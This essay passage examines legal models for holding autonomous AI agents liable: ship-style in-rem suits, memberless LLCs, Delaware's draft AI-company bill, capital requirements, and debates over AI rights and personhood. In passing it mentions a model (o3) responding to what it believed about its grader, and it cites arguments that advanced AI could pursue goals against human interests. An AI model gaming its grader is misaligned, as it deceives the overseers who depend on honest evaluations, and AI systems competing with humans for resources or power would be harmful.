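Attribution works only if there is someone to attribute the act to. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms somebody. They propose letting the victim sue the system itself, as a claimant can sue a ship whose owner is out of reach. A court could seize the system's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

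Leibo and colleagues think of personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that lawmakers can take apart. A system could therefore be liable without being able to vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. In its simplest form, the ship model grants liability and nothing else. (They also suggest a different bundle for an AI that a family might come to regard as an ancestor. In that case people would owe duties to the AI, as New Zealand's law now recognises duties to the Whanganui River.)

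Unlike a ship, a program can run in several countries at once, so a court that arrests one copy may leave the others working. Leibo and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They say an AI system would need a stable "address", such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, so that courts could find and identify it.

It is also unclear whose money the court would be seizing. Something that isn't a legal person can't own anything, so when the owner dies, the system's funds presumably belong to the owner's estate, which the victim may be able to sue in the ordinary way. If nobody knows who the owner is, a court can sometimes proceed against the money itself, without treating the money as a person or supposing that a machine did wrong. In 2020, for example, the American government brought a forfeiture case against about 69,370 bitcoins connected with Silk Road, an online drug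 market.

### Putting the system inside a company

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed a way to give software the powers of a company without new legislation. Someone forms a limited liability company (LLC) and becomes its only member. They adopt an operating agreement that requires the company to act on a program's output, and then resign. If the law allows the company to continue without members, the program then controls a company that can own property, make contracts and sue.

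Lawyers disagree about whether this would work. American LLC statutes often dissolve a company that has had no members for some months, and Bayern's argument depends on avoiding such rules. GovTech reported that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said an AI probably couldn't start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, took the possibility seriously and wanted it banned. According to *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, LoPucki warned that such companies would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes.

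*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a draft bill, would create a supervised "artificial intelligence company" with an AI agent as its manager. Its only member, a person or an ordinary company, would have to keep enough capital in it, and the company would have to hold at least a minimum amount, set by the secretary of state, in cash or something close to it. The scheme would last 30 months, and officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it. By 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026), and the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee had asked the governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026).

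The draft defines an AI agent as software that acts autonomously to implement "specific, predetermined goals", so it requires goal-directed agency but not moral agency. Courts would presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. They would also presume that the agent and the company know any fact the agent can derive from its training, which could be a great deal for a model trained on much of the internet. This goes further than *Meridian*, where the company knew only what Koo actually knew.

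The draft even counts the AI agent as a "person" where that word refers to the manager. But the company owns the property and owes the debts, and the AI seems to have no property or debts of its own. It would be like DeMott's minor, who can bind a principal to a deal that wouldn't bind the minor. The company model therefore makes the company, rather than the AI that manages it, a full legal agent.

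In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Karsten Brensing proposes that an AI system run an operating company with a limited purpose. A holding company under human control would own that company and bear the ultimate liability. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union is in development.

### Who pays for the mangoes

Suppose someone releases an agent that books space on cargo ships for small importers. It charges a commission, pays for its own servers and keeps the rest in a digital wallet, which now holds $40,000. The agent puts a container of mangoes on the wrong ship and the importer loses $100,000. A careful human broker wouldn't have made the mistake, and nobody can discover who released the agent.

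| Model | Who pays | From what | What the importer recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Whoever released the agent | Everything they own | Nothing, unless someone finds them |
| Ship | The agent, at least formally | The wallet | At most $40,000 |
| Company without members | The company | The same $40,000 | At most $40,000 |
| Company with $150,000 of required capital | The company | Its capital | $100,000 |

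Attribution would be best for the importer if the owner were known. As things are, the importer could try suing the firm that developed the underlying model or the one that rented out the servers, but would probably have to prove that the firm was at fault or had supplied a defective product.

The figures for the ship model are optimistic. A court can take the wallet only if it can obtain the key, or if a company such as a currency exchange controls the money. Selling the software may raise nothing, because people can copy it for free. If the hidden owner has been withdrawing profits every month, the court can't recover those either.

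The much better result in the last row depends on the owner registering a company and depositing $150,000 in it, which an anonymous owner would be unlikely to do. A capital requirement would help this importer only if unregistered agents were hard to run, for instance because exchanges and server companies refused to deal with them. Under Brensing's scheme, the holding company could cover a shortfall, but only if the owner had registered.

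The models also differ in whom they deter. Suppose that checking each booking would cost the owner $3,000 in all and cut the chance of a $100,000 loss from 10% to 5%. The check saves $5,000 on average, so it is worth buying. But an owner who can lose at most $K$ saves only $0.05K$, and will buy it for selfish reasons only if

$$0.05K > 3{,}000, \quad\text{or}\quad K > 60{,}000$$

An owner whom victims can trace buys the check because the full $100,000 is at stake. A hidden owner risks only the $40,000 in the wallet and doesn't buy it. An owner who has had to put $150,000 into a company buys the check, because the company could lose the whole $100,000. A legislature that wants careful owners therefore has to consider the amount of capital at least as much as who or what counts as the defendant.

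If an AI agent's owner is dead, only the agent itself is left to deter. A ship can't be deterred, and arresting one works because somebody wants it back. An agent with goals might be different, since it needs money and computing power to pursue them. AI Frontiers argues that the threat of losing these could influence an agent even if it isn't conscious. This seems possible in principle, since a rat learns to avoid a lever that shocks it whether or not it deserves the shock. But the agent would have to know about the law and act more carefully because of it. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 showed a model responding to what it believed about its grader, which doesn't show that it would respond to a court. AI Frontiers acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would work.

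### Whether personhood would protect the makers

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman, drawing on work by Joanna Bryson and two co-authors, objects that this could let manufacturers avoid liability. If a driverless car were a legal person, its maker could argue that an injured cyclist should sue the car, which owns nothing. People can already use companies to shield themselves from liability, though courts can sometimes hold them responsible if they used the company for fraud. Chesterman thinks that giving similar protection to the engineers who build AI systems would make matters worse.

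One reply is to require the AI to have money or insurance, which would address the problem of a car that can't pay damages. Another is that making the AI liable doesn't have to make anyone else less liable. When an employee injures someone while working, the victim can often sue both the employee and the employer, and a legislature could treat an AI system and its maker the same way.

The Delaware plan shows why the objection is still serious. According to Spotlight Delaware, its main drafter, the lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, said that it seeks to protect owners from liability for what the AI does. Owners would lose this protection if they failed to capitalise the company or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). Owners of ordinary companies have much the same protection, but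 those companies also have human directors, whom victims can sometimes sue and courts can sometimes jail, while a company managed by an AI has nobody in that position.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez answer that AI systems will do business anyway, and will do it offshore, beyond the reach of any court, unless they have a supervised legal form. Both have a stake in the plan, since Nay's company leads the partnership developing it and Patibanda-Sanchez would sit on the committee that admits companies. Their answer is plausible for honest businesses, but someone who wants to avoid courts can still go offshore after Delaware passes its law.

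The objection is about limits on liability, which a state can grant with or without making AI systems legal persons. It could make an AI system a legal person and still hold its maker fully liable, or classify the system as a tool and still limit the maker's liability.

### The fear of a "rights monster"

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that almost any right granted to AI would start a slide towards humans losing power to machines. They distinguish "natural" personhood, which a being deserves because of what it is, from the "juristic" kind that companies have. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one wouldn't have the right sort of consciousness for natural personhood, partly because many copies of it can run at once. They think juristic personhood is dangerous too, including the indirect form that Delaware is considering.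 They would require that humans control AI systems, that the systems be registered, and that courts be able to read their decisions.

The slide is a prediction about politics, since a right to own property doesn't entail a right to vote. History gives the prediction some support. *Should AIs be people too?*, from the Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre works, contrasts the "thick" personhood of citizens with a "thin" kind for companies that doesn't include free speech. But American courts gave companies free speech rights step by step, and Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects that lawyers could argue for AI rights by analogy with those of companies.

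Because AI systems can be copied, the worry about votes is plausible. In a 2018 referendum in Newark, Delaware, a single property manager cast 31 votes through different companies. The city responded by changing its voting rules, and the companies kept their property. That supports AI Frontiers' suggestion of narrow bans, for example on AI voting or AI access to the stock market. But Hoel and Aguirre have a stronger case about property than about votes, because a city can correct a referendum more easily than a country can take back wealth from systems that already control a large part of its economy.

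Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that refusing AI systems rights is more dangerous than granting them. They expect advanced systems to pursue goals that people don't share, which would put the systems in competition with humans. If a system can own property and make enforceable contracts, they argue, it can gain from trade and has something to lose in a fight. The argument requires the system to have goals, but not a conscience or feelings. It also requires people to be able to enforce contracts against a system that may be cleverer than they are.

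In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon respond to the fear that a system with rights could not be stopped. They argue that even a right to continued existence would permit an off-switch that saved the system's state so that someone could restart it later. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. This is a reasonable answer to the legal worry, but Hoel and Aguirre also worry about what such a system might own by the time anyone wants to switch it off.

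### "Companies are persons, so AI can be"

This inference is correct if it means that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person. Larkfield 212 Ltd has neither goals nor a conscience, so lacking either can't disqualify an AI system. Chesterman agrees that states could do this but thinks that, for now, none should.

Oklahoma gives companies legal rights even though people made them, which weakens one argument against AI personhood. Cody Maynard, the sponsor of a bill in Oklahoma, argued that AI deserves no more rights than a hammer because people made it as a tool, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

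The fact that companies are legal persons doesn't show that AI should be one too, although people often argue this way. The reasons for making companies legal persons mostly concern the people in them, who want to pool their money and limit what they can lose. Fines deter a company because its managers and shareholders care about them. An AI system has no shareholders unless someone puts it inside a company, in which case the company is already a legal person.

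The comparison seems to persuade people. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) asked 1,270 people online about eleven possible rights for future AI systems and robots. Respondents opposed most of these rights, but became more favourable after reading about non-human entities that already have rights.

### "Legal personhood would concede moral status"

If this were true, registering Larkfield would have meant accepting that it matters for its own sake, and dissolving it might wrong it. Lawyers have long distinguished being a legal person from mattering for one's own sake. Hoel and Aguirre note that Pope Innocent IV is traditionally credited with the idea of the fictional person, which he used in a commentary of 1250 to explain how a monastery could have rights although it had no soul.

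Legislators often conflate legal personhood with moral status. Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin declare both that AI has no consciousness and that it can't own property, as though the second depended on the first. The sponsor of Ohio's bill has appealed to the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God. Liebman (2026), who studied the legislative histories of the state laws, concludes that legislators use "personhood" as an indeterminate and political concept. So although legal personhood doesn't entail moral status, granting it to AI might lead some people to believe that AI has moral status. That is a reason to use another term, such as "registered entity", for a system that only needs to be liable.

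Survey evidence suggests that the public separates these questions better than the bills do. In 2021 Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked 1,061 American adults about several groups, including companies and AI systems that could feel pleasure and pain. Only about a third would ever grant such an AI legal personhood, fewer than for any other group, including companies. But respondents wanted the law to protect it more than it protects companies. They evidently didn't think that deserving more protection gives something a better claim to legal personhood.

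People are less consistent about punishment. In 2021, Gabriel Lima and colleagues reported two studies with 3,559 participants, who wanted to punish AI systems for causing harm although they didn't think the systems had mental states. The participants also doubted that punishment would deter the systems or give them what they deserved, and they were unwilling to let the systems own assets, which they would need to pay a fine. Both papers came out before ChatGPT, and people who now talk to an AI system every day may answer differently.
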